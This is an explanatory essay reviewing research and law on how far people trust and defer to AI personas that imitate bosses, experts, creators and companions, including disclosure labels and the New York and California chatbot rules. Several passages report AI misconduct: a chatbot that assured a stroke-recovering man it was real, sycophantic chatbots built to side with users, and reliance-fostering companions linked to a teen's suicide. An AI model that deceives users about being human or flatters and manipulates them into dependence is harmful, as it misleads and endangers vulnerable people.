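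Memory seems more important in these Reddit posts than in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a companion's memory gives users a sense of shared history, so forgotten details or a change of model can feel like damage to a relationship. The trial's four weeks of short conversations may have been too little time for that sense to develop. Reddit users who write about a companion are also likely to be unusually involved with it.

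In one widely reported case, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III used a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to a lawsuit by his mother, he became deeply attached to the chatbot, withdrew from offline activities and experienced it as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. His attachment could have come from the character, the chatbot's replies or both, and the character was fictional, so the case doesn't show how a real person's identity would affect attachment.

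In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for behaviors associated with emotional overreliance, such as depending mainly on the AI for comfort or deferring to it on important decisions. At least one of these behaviors appeared in 63% of the histories, but only about 10% of users' messages contained any. Observable harm appeared in about 12 histories (10.5%). The sample excluded purely role-play transcripts, and people who donate their chats may differ from other users.

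Nguyen and colleagues treat affection for an AI as harmless in itself. They worry when reliance becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens users' confidence in their own judgment.

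## Do people follow an AI that speaks for their boss or an expert?

People can also defer to an AI without liking it or the person it imitates. An employee who dislikes the chief executive may still do what the executive's AI recommends, because the executive controls budgets and promotions.

A boss's authority differs from an expert's because a boss can decide the matter in question. If a boss says that a launch will wait until June, it waits, so an AI that speaks for the boss does its job if it predicts what the boss would decide, even when the decision is a poor one. An AI that speaks for a doctor has to be right about whether a mole is harmless, because the doctor can't make it harmless by saying so.

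### The Wade test

In *The Wade Test*, named after a company's CEO, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) tested whether employees could tell the CEO's answers from those of an AI trained on the CEO's past messages. The company had 800 employees, according to a blog summary, *How Would We Feel If The CEO ... Was Really A Bot?*. The researchers picked ten of the 148 questions that new hires had asked at a recent question-and-answer session and got answers from the CEO and the AI. They then invited all employees to guess which was which. Most of the 105 who took part had been at the company for at least three years.

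Employees correctly identified whether the CEO or the AI had written an answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the CEO's answers and 57% of the AI's, so they mistook 43% of the AI's answers for the CEO's. If the test contained equal numbers of each, about 59% of the answers they attributed to the CEO were genuine (61 ÷ (61 + 43)). If the AI wrote nine answers in ten and employees were no better at telling them apart, that share would fall to about 14%.

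Employees who had been at the company for several years did only slightly better than chance at telling the CEO's answers from the AI's, although colleagues should be better judges of an imitation than fans are. Many of them may have known the CEO mainly through written messages like those the AI had learned to imitate. They also knew that some of the answers were artificial, so an employee reading an ordinary message, with less reason to be suspicious, would probably do worse.

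Employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed the AI had written it, whether or not it had. On its own, this doesn't show that the belief lowered the rating, because someone might have concluded that an answer came from the AI after finding it vague.

The second study dealt with this problem by mislabeling some of the answers. A general audience read answers that CEOs had given on earnings calls and answers from an AI that imitated those CEOs, with some of each labeled as the other. People again rated the answers labeled as AI less helpful, regardless of who had produced them. So the label itself must have lowered the ratings, at least among people who didn't work for those CEOs.

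### Why a helpful answer is not the same as an influential one

Employees often act on answers they find unhelpful. If a CEO's AI replies that there will be no raises this year, a manager may find that useless and still take raises out of the budget. Employees also praise answers they then ignore, such as a thoughtful one about career development. The employees in the Wade test had nothing to decide, since most had long ago settled the questions that new hires ask.

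A lower helpfulness rating can also be a sensible response to the label rather than prejudice against AI. When a CEO writes "we have no plans for layoffs", employees learn something about the CEO's intentions and can hold the CEO to it later. The same sentence from an AI is a prediction of what the CEO would say, so it tells them less about those intentions and gives them no commitment from the CEO.

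The researchers didn't record how employees responded to right and wrong answers, so we can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' two rates from the Wade test. The test is still some of the most direct evidence on named personas, because its first study used a real person the participants worked for.

The penalty can also affect the real CEO. Employees in the first study attributed 39% of the CEO's own answers to the AI. Employees who know that their CEO sometimes uses an AI double may discount messages the CEO wrote personally.

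### Messages that a boss is supposed to write

How much trust a boss loses by using AI seems to depend on what the message is for. Coman and Cardon surveyed 1,100 full-time American professionals about emails written with different amounts of AI help. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring and confident* reports that 93% agreed the supervisor was the author when the supervisor had used a little help, compared with 25% in one version with heavy help. HR Dive reports that more than 80% considered supervisors sincere when they used a little help, compared with 40% to 52% when they used a lot.

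In remarks published by USC Marshall, Cardon said there is "almost no penalty" when a manager uses AI for a little editing. But employees who think AI did most of the writing conclude that the manager doesn't care, and may doubt the manager's competence. In his other research, the penalty was larger for sympathy notes and performance reviews than for routine information.

*The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyzed 1,250 interviews with professionals, offers an explanation. People ordinarily treat a colleague's message as evidence of that colleague's competence and commitment, and AI makes that inference less reliable. A thank-you note normally shows that a manager noticed someone's work and spent a few minutes on it, but a note written by software may show neither. This matters less for a meeting reminder, which only has to give the right time.

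Managers seem to anticipate this. In four preregistered studies, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders were reluctant to let AI handle conversations with employees, mainly because they felt their role required them to show care. They were less reluctant to delegate the same communication to a human. If leaders act on these preferences, they will use their doubles mostly for information and approvals, where employees mind least.

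In Coman and Cardon's survey, though, the supervisor still sent the email and was responsible for it. If an AI answers employees by itself, they may judge it more harshly, or they may excuse it because nobody is pretending to have written the message.

### What employees expect from a manager's AI

Workshops that Hu and colleagues ran with 13 managers and 10 workers suggest why people might obey an AI that speaks for their boss. Participants wrote short stories about a future in which managers had AI clones, then discussed them in character. Several expected a clone to have more authority than a human assistant sent in the manager's place. "Even though it's a clone, it's your leader's clone," said one manager, who thought it would not distort the message as another person might. Participants also expected workers to be more open with the clone of a manager they already trusted than with a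 generic agent.

Workers expected the trust a clone gets from its manager to fade. They said that if a manager sent a clone to a one-on-one meeting, they would conclude that their work was unimportant. One asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. Another said he would leave a clone's presentation running in the background, as he might with a video call when his camera was off. A clone may therefore have its manager's authority to give instructions but still not hold workers' attention.

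They did not consider a closer imitation better. One manager found the idea of a clone that perfectly copied her speech "uncanny and inauthentic", and some workers said they would be more anxious if they couldn't tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone. Others preferred a cartoon or a glowing orb with a voice, which they considered less deceptive. Adding a realistic face to increase trust could instead reduce it among employees, although Howard's students responded well to a virtual double that looked and sounded like him.

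These are all predictions by people imagining the technology. Managers and workers attended the same sessions, so some workers may have been reluctant to admit how readily they would obey, even though the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers. The workshops are a good source of hypotheses about authority, but they can't show how often people would follow a clone's advice.

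### The cost of doubting the boss's AI

An employee who doubts an anonymous tool can ignore it, but doubting an answer with the boss's name on it may look like doubting the boss. The employee also has to take the question to someone, possibly the boss, who set up the AI to avoid having to answer such questions.

Suppose that following a wrong answer would cause an employee 10 units of trouble, and that challenging the answer would prevent this but cause 2 units of trouble through awkwardness. Challenging it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong is above 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. In general, if a challenge causes c units of trouble and following a wrong answer causes h, the threshold is c ÷ h. For an anonymous tool, c is close to zero, so even a slight suspicion justifies a challenge. A boss's name raises c, and therefore the threshold, and it may also make the employee less suspicious.

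Whether the employee speaks up also depends on who takes the blame. If the company excuses anyone who followed the clone, h might fall from 10 to 4, and the employee would stay silent unless the answer was more likely wrong than right. The workers in Hu and colleagues' workshops didn't expect to be excused. One said that if she revised her work on the agent's advice and it backfired, "I'm probably the one who takes the fall." That gives her a reason to check the advice, but she risks annoying her manager if she objects to it. Managers worried instead that they would return from a trip to find themselves responsible for things their clones had said.

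Refusing to use the clone at all could be riskier for workers. A manager and a worker predicted that companies would replace people who refused with people who complied. Another worker thought refusal would succeed only in industries where talent is scarce. Participants suggested giving workers a protected right to ask for a human, which would make it safer for them to doubt the clone without changing the AI.

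An employee may privately consider the clone's advice foolish but follow it anyway to avoid the consequences of ignoring it, so a trust questionnaire would miss the problem. A researcher could detect it by having employees make similar decisions twice, once where the boss will see whether they followed the clone and once in private. The difference would measure how often employees follow the clone only because the boss will see.

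A clone could also make it easier to disagree. Participants imagined workers raising requests with it that they wouldn't dare put to a manager, and job applicants asking it awkward questions. One worker wanted it to keep track of what her boss said on different days, as evidence in case the boss changed position. These benefits depend on who can read the conversations. An employee who rehearses a pitch with the Allaire skill can tell it that it's wrong without social consequences, as long as nobody tells Allaire.

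### A clone of one's own voice

An AI can also gain trust from a voice with no authority behind it. *Digital Lyrebirds*, published in *Management Science*, reports experiments in which an AI spoke to participants in a copy of their own voice. The most detailed figures come from a 2022 conference version, *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, by Schanke, Burtch and Ray. The 1,118 participants phoned in and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the software enough speech to clone a voice. Each then decided whether to play an investment game with a partner, which was always an AI.

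A participant who opted in depended on the partner, who could either keep the money or roll a die that gave both players a five-in-six chance of a payoff. Some participants first received a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll. The reported results work out as follows:

| Message from the partner | Participants who opted in |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Text | 83% |
| Default computer voice | 79% |
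| Clone of the participant's voice | 86% |

The cloned voice persuaded significantly more people than the default voice, but not significantly more than plain text. It may only have made up for whatever put people off about the default voice.

Telling participants that their partner was an AI did not reduce the clone's effect. With the clone, 89.5% opted in when Schanke and colleagues disclosed this, compared with about 83% when they didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but disclosure is unlikely to have lowered the rate much. In the published version, they likewise report no evidence that disclosure weakens a voice clone's effect. Many participants may have already guessed that they were listening to a machine, because the clones were made from telephone recordings and sounded rough.

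The AI in this game always kept its promise to roll the die. If it had kept the money instead, just as many people might have trusted the same voice and lost money. Unlike most studies of named people, the experiment measured behavior, but it can only show that people trusted the AI more, not that their trust was better placed.

The result is also weaker evidence about a boss's voice than it seems. The researchers attribute the effect partly to a feeling of similarity. In a follow-up, 666 people who all knew their partner was an AI were more likely to opt in when its voice was acoustically closer to their own. A boss's voice is familiar but usually doesn't resemble the employee's. In Kuch and colleagues' experiment, the cloned voices of creators whom participants followed had no significant effect on trust. Employees may still listen to a clone of their boss's voice because of who the boss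 is, rather than because the voice is familiar.

### Doctors, professors and other experts

When a question has a right answer, an expert's name gives people a better reason to follow an AI's advice than a boss's name does, as long as the AI reproduces the expert's knowledge. Users usually can't tell whether it does. Howard's virtual double impressed his students, and Qi and colleagues' copies of experts earned trust when they seemed intelligent, but neither result shows whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

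Studies of unnamed AI "experts" would be even weaker evidence. People expect an adviser with a title such as "doctor" to be competent, but their own doctor's name also reminds them of years of appointments. A patient might follow the named version more readily, or notice that it missed an allergy the real doctor would have remembered.

Mistakes by a boss's AI can also come to light sooner than mistakes by an expert's AI. If a CEO's AI approves a proposal and the CEO then rejects it, the employee learns within days that the AI was wrong. Participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops expected such reversals to waste meetings and work. After a few reversals, most people would learn to wait for the real boss. A patient whose doctor's AI gives bad advice about a mole may not find out for years, and until then has no reason to trust the doctor's name less.

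### Does the name lend authority, or does the AI take it away?

A known name might lend its authority to the AI, or people might stop respecting the name once they know that an AI is using it. Both can be true, because each involves a different comparison. Choudhury and colleagues compared the AI with the real CEO and found that the AI did worse. Workshop participants mostly compared a clone with a generic agent or a human stand-in, and expected the clone to do better.

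In Pan's first handbag experiment, the supposed AI copy of a real influencer seemed more credible than a wholly artificial influencer but less warm than the human. The Wade test's labels distinguished only between a CEO and an AI, so the test can't show whether people would find an AI with the CEO's name more helpful than one with no name.

A person's name is most likely to give an AI authority when that person has approved its use and will stand by its answers. One manager in the workshops proposed assigning each clone a level, so that people could ignore any clone below "Gold" and a clone above that level could give any command. The name is also more likely to add authority when the question is routine, because employees want a quick ruling and don't care who typed it, or when the boss can see who complied. Much of the evidence for these conditions comes from what people expected of clones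 they had never used.

The AI is most likely to reduce authority when the message matters because a particular person wrote it, as with praise, condolences or a promise. The same should happen when employees feel that the boss is avoiding them, or when the boss has overruled the AI before. The evidence here is stronger because the second Wade study assigned its labels and Coman and Cardon compared different amounts of AI help. But it consists of ratings, and an employee can think less of a boss for using an AI and still do what the AI says.

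A person can give an AI that speaks for them the authority to make decisions, but not their expertise. Allaire could announce that his skill may approve expenses up to a certain amount, and its approvals would then be as valid as his. A doctor can authorize an AI to book appointments or renew a prescription, but can't make its opinion of a mole correct by authorizing it.

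## Does a label saying "this is AI" change how far people rely on it?

An identity label (a notice that the speaker or content is AI) can correct only people who didn't already know. Employees who open the Allaire skill know they are using AI, but an employee who gets a chat message from Allaire's account may assume Allaire typed it.

Text with no named author falls in between. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed Americans AI-written messages about public policy. When nothing identified the author, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. About 69% of these readers could therefore have learned something new from a label. That share should be close to zero among people who phone Lennybot.

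### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required identity labels since August 2, 2026. *You Talkin' to Me?*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, identifies four obligations in the article and notes that one system can trigger several. Two of the four matter most for named personas.

The first covers chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people. Their providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The Act makes an exception when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The makers of a product called Lennybot could argue that it qualifies for this exception. A company whose bot answers messages in an executive's name without telling anyone would have a much weaker case.

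The second duty covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer, meaning the organization or professional using the system, must disclose that the content is artificial. A convincing clone of Rachitsky's voice could count as a deepfake. The definition leaves out text, so it doesn't cover a typed answer in Allaire's style, though the chatbot rule would still apply. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive notice.

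Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the rules but aren't legally binding. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read, and those with systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

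Nothing in Article 50 requires a maker to tell users whether an answer reflects the named person's views.

### Closeness and clicks

Labels most clearly affect how people feel about a conversation partner and whether they engage at all. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two preregistered trials with 492 students in Germany. Each student spent about 15 minutes trading answers to questions with a partner. Either real students or PaLM 2, an older Google model playing invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance. Afterwards, participants rated their closeness to the partner on a nine-point scale.

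When everyone believed the partner was human and the questions were personal, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the real students' answers (4.48 against 3.85). The AI characters revealed more about themselves, which may explain the difference. With small talk, the difference was not significant.

Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation and removed the AI's advantage. Closeness still grew during the conversation, by 1.03 points among participants who thought they were talking to an AI and 1.21 among those who thought their partner was human. Participants also wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI, which Kleinert and colleagues take as a sign of lower motivation.

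The trials measured trust with a real-money game, but 47% of participants gave their partner the maximum amount. That left too little variation to analyze, so the trials can't show whether the label changed trust as well as closeness. The partners were also strangers, whereas a fan of Caryn Marjorie would come to CarynAI with existing feelings about her, which a label might not affect in the same way.

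Labels can also reduce engagement outside the laboratory. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that a virtual influencer was AI reduced link clicks and video plays of at least three seconds, particularly when the influencer looked highly realistic. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt misled when someone they had taken for a human turned out to be artificial.

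Among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, the pattern reversed, and highly realistic influencers with a disclosure got more engagement than less realistic ones. The disclosure presumably surprised these people less. If so, a label should only slightly reduce engagement among Lennybot's regular callers.

A label could reduce clicks, which would keep people from hearing a video's good advice as well as its bad advice.

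### Arguments that persuade despite the label

An AI label often makes little difference to whether people are persuaded by an argument they have read. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 participants a message about a policy, randomly labelling it as from an "expert AI model", labelling it as from a human policy expert, or leaving it unlabelled. On average, the messages moved participants' views of the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect.

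Of the participants who saw the label, 95% believed it, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. But calling the model an "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI, and a label without that word might have more effect. The researchers had also corrected the messages' factual errors, so the experiment shows only that the label didn't stop people from accepting accurate arguments. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* provides some evidence about inaccurate arguments. In that study, misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI.

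Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the same in conversation. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it. Participants' confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Introducing the model as an "expert" rather than an AI made no significant difference. However, only 45% clearly took the expert for a human in their comments, and 21% suspected an AI.

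A more recent experiment contradicts this result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. Because the chatbot was arguing against a false belief, the accurate label made people less likely to accept good advice.

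Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and that they have grown warier of it in general since the earlier study. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the partner they were told was human. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those told it was. If these doubters were harder to persuade, dropping them would have made the human label look more effective than it was.

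*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a well-known philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. GPT-4 answered readers' dilemmas from the column, using one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style. In the main experiment, which had 642 participants, those who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human adviser 73% of the time. Those who read both answers chose GPT-4's as more useful 54% of the time when the sources were hidden and 47% of the time when they were disclosed.

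The AI therefore lost about 7 percentage points when it was labeled, much less than it gained once people could read its advice. But the researchers presented the AI as an AI, not as Appiah's double, and ethical dilemmas have no answer key for judging which choices were good.

### A confession that viewers know is fake

The closest evidence on imitating a person comes from Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In two of their three experiments, a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on video to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, seemed to admit to eating meat. Some viewers saw a deepfake, and others saw a real recording of an actor performing the same script. Some people in each group first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

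The table shows how many viewers in the second and third experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Palmer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Palmer, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The warning clearly helped, but about half the viewers still relied on a fake confession. Even among people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% in each experiment used it to conclude that the person was guilty. When noise hid the incriminating words in Carter's video, only 10% to 12% reached that conclusion.

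Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some viewers may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a moviegoer accepts that a character committed a murder. The viewers also had no earlier opinion of Carter or Palmer. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result with politicians. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the ill feeling had faded by the end of the week.

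When an AI speaks as a named person, the risk is that people attribute its statements to that person. If people hold a confession against someone who they know never made it, Lennybot's callers may credit Rachitsky with opinions that they know software produced. They would have more reason to do so, since Lennybot draws on his work, while a fake confession has no connection to what its subject did. An AI label alone is unlikely to stop them.

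### Why some labels matter more than others

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a label on people who already knew they were using a chatbot. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI instructed to side with them. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." This banner had no detectable effect on their trust, on how right they thought they had been, or on their willingness to make amends. Stronger banners, which warned that the AI might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered trust slightly but didn't detectably reduce the AI's influence.

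People can learn something they didn't know from a label on an image. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on misleading AI images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels reduced people's stated willingness to share the posts less, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

| Outcome | What the comparison group was told | Effect of the AI label |
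|---|---|---|
| Closeness (Kleinert and colleagues) | The partner is human | About 0.25 standard deviations lower |
| Belief in COVID-19 conspiracies (Ballot and colleagues) | The partner is human | Correction about 6 points smaller |
| Belief in conspiracies and other weak claims (Boissin and colleagues) | The partner is an "expert" | No significant difference |
| Views on policy (Gallegos and colleagues) | Nothing | No significant difference |
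| Belief in claims from AI images (*Labeling AI-generated media online*) | Nothing | 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations lower |
| View of one's own conflict (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Nothing, but they knew it was a chatbot | No significant difference |

This is partly because of what people already knew. The label changed how close people felt to their partner when those who didn't see it thought the partner was human, but it had no effect when everyone knew they were using a chatbot. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result. Labels made content seem less accurate, but the effect shrank when the researchers first drew people's attention to the use of AI in writing.

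Prior knowledge can't explain why the labels failed in the policy and conspiracy experiments, because many participants would have thought a human was speaking if there had been no label. They probably had reasons for belief that didn't depend on the author. An argument about drug imports, for example, is equally good whoever wrote it. The source matters more for a photograph, which is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, and for closeness, which usually requires someone to feel close to. Ballot and colleagues' result fits this account less well, unless people rely more on who is speaking when the question is about health.

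If this is right, an AI label should matter most when people would otherwise take advice on the person's word. "Trust me, don't raise money this year" is persuasive from Rachitsky because of who he is. Learning that the speaker was software would give users good reason to reconsider if they had thought Rachitsky himself was on the phone, but not if they already knew it was software and trusted it anyway because of his name.

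The name can also counteract the AI label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the overall quality of the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. A labeled AI persona of a famous investor signals both expertise and AI authorship, and none of these experiments shows which one users would give more weight.

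The word "AI" does not always lower confidence, either. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of assessments related to the 2024 Olympics, participants were more confident in their own judgments after getting information labeled as AI than information labeled as expert, possibly because people prefer AI to experts for sports forecasts.

### The same discount for right and wrong advice

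Even if a label makes people rely on AI less, it may not help them judge when to rely on it. The notice above the Allaire skill is the same whether the answer below it is right or wrong, so an employee can't use it to decide which answers to follow. It can help only indirectly, for example by prompting the employee to check the facts.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a general discount from better judgment. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

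- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- caution = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose people accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.5. If a label lowers these shares to 44% and 26%, people become more cautious, but their sensitivity stays at about 0.5. If the label lowers only the share of wrong answers they accept, to 26%, sensitivity rises to about 0.9. A study that tested only wrong answers would find the same improvement in both cases.

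Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, measured how AI labels affect people's reliance on news posts. They asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States to judge whether posts were true. Both true and false claims appeared with AI-generated and human-made images, so labels could help only if people judged the claim rather than the image.

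Labels didn't make people better at telling true claims from false ones. Sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When a false claim came with an AI image, labeling the image raised the share of people who correctly rejected the claim from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people treated the label as a sign of whether the claim itself was true, so they also became less willing to believe true claims with labeled images and more willing to believe false claims with unlabeled, human-made images.

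The same could happen at Circle. If every answer from the Allaire skill carried a label, employees might trust Allaire's own unlabeled messages more. The labels would help them tell which words are his, but not whether he is right.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments provide a second, rougher test, because some viewers read the warning before a real recording. In the Carter experiment, the warning reduced reliance on the deepfake by 39 percentage points and on the real recording by 24, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the Palmer experiment, the reductions were 31 and 4 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 70 tries. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it suggests that a warning can sometimes help viewers tell a deepfake from a real recording.

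Viewers who decided a video was fake mostly pointed to flaws in the video, so the warning may have prompted them to look for flaws that were there. Bad advice from a persona usually has no such visible flaws.

None of the experiments on persuasion and advice gave people a mix of right and wrong advice with and without an AI label, so none lets us calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates. Boissin's and Ballot's chatbots argued against poorly supported beliefs, and Gallegos and colleagues removed the errors from their messages. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot took the user's side whether or not the user deserved it. The experiments also didn't use a named persona.

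A label that makes people trust all of an AI's advice less hurts their accuracy most when the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If a label had made them override more often in the same proportions, they would have lost about two right answers for every error they avoided.

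Feedback on an AI's accuracy can correct how far people rely on it in a way that a label can't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was consistently right or consistently wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant was at least as persuasive as the accurate one (48% versus 38%).

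## Do repeated reminders, disclaimers and the chatbot's own answers help?

The AI notice in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with Billie scrolled off the screen after a few messages. To guard against this, a service can repeat the notice, keep a disclaimer next to every answer, or make sure the chatbot identifies itself as an AI when asked.

### What New York and California require

New York requires the operator of an AI companion to tell all users, repeatedly, that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's business law, the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the effective date as November 5, 2025.

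California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

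The California law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. CarynAI would almost certainly have qualified. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), notes that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company markets it, so Lennybot might qualify too. The Allaire skill probably wouldn't, because the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as a business's operations or internal research.

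A CarynAI fan paying a dollar a minute would have spent $180 before the first three-hour reminder. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew attached to a warm chatbot over a month, but they talked to it for only 5 to 10 minutes a day and would never have seen a reminder. People like them would see only New York's opening notice, which is an ordinary identity label repeated daily.

California is about to replace its rules for minors with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its new duties begin that July. Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The new law relies much more on product design than the current rules do. According to its sponsors' press release, *A Victory for Children* (California State Senate), default settings that only a parent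 can change will limit how long children use a chatbot and how much it remembers. Operators will also be liable if they don't take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery and manipulation that fosters reliance. Eichen and Leong add that the law excludes chatbots that employers provide to their own staff or that colleges offer solely for education, which would cover most AI versions of executives and professors.

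### Could a reminder do harm?

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders may fail or hurt people. The paper comments on existing research and doesn't report a trial. They cite the finding that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo explains in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that these people expect software not to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment that legislators want to prevent.

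If users already know they are talking to software, a reminder tells them nothing new, so it isn't obvious why it would lead them to confide more. It would have to work by making them think about a fact they already know. That may happen, but thinking about it could just as easily make the relationship feel less real.

The experiments are weak evidence against the idea that thinking about AI makes people open up. Participants in both Kleinert's and Warren-Smith's experiments wrote less to a partner introduced as software. But the researchers assigned those partners, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about people who seek out a chatbot because they find humans harder to talk to.

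Ibrahim and colleagues' test of an "AI, not human" banner is the closest thing to a trial of constant reminders. The banner had no detectable effect on trust, which fits the claim that reminders achieve little, but the result may not apply to someone who has talked to the same AI companion for months.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could cause distress. Research on what they call a "bittersweet paradox" describes people who draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. Someone who already feels isolated may feel more alone after hearing that their one source of support is software. They fear that, in the worst case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. In an interview for *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had written "I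 will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other problems caused both. These concerns are a good reason to word reminders carefully, but they don't show that a reminder has ever contributed to a death.

Higley's interview describes New York's reminder as including the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section only requires an operator to state that the user isn't communicating with a human. An operator can therefore comply without telling a lonely person that nobody cares about them.

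Timing is harder to adjust. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they want research on when to pause them. New York's section on reminders makes no exception for a user in distress. But a separate section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, already requires companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companions could use the same detection to decide when to delay a reminder, if the law allowed it.

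### Who might need reminding

The case for reminders is strongest for people who don't know, or forget, that they are talking to software. A daily notice from outside the conversation could have contradicted Billie when it assured Wongbandue that it was real. A three-hour reminder might never have appeared in so short an exchange. California's notice for adults might not have helped either, because it is required only when a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, and one that misleads a man recovering from a stroke might not meet that test.

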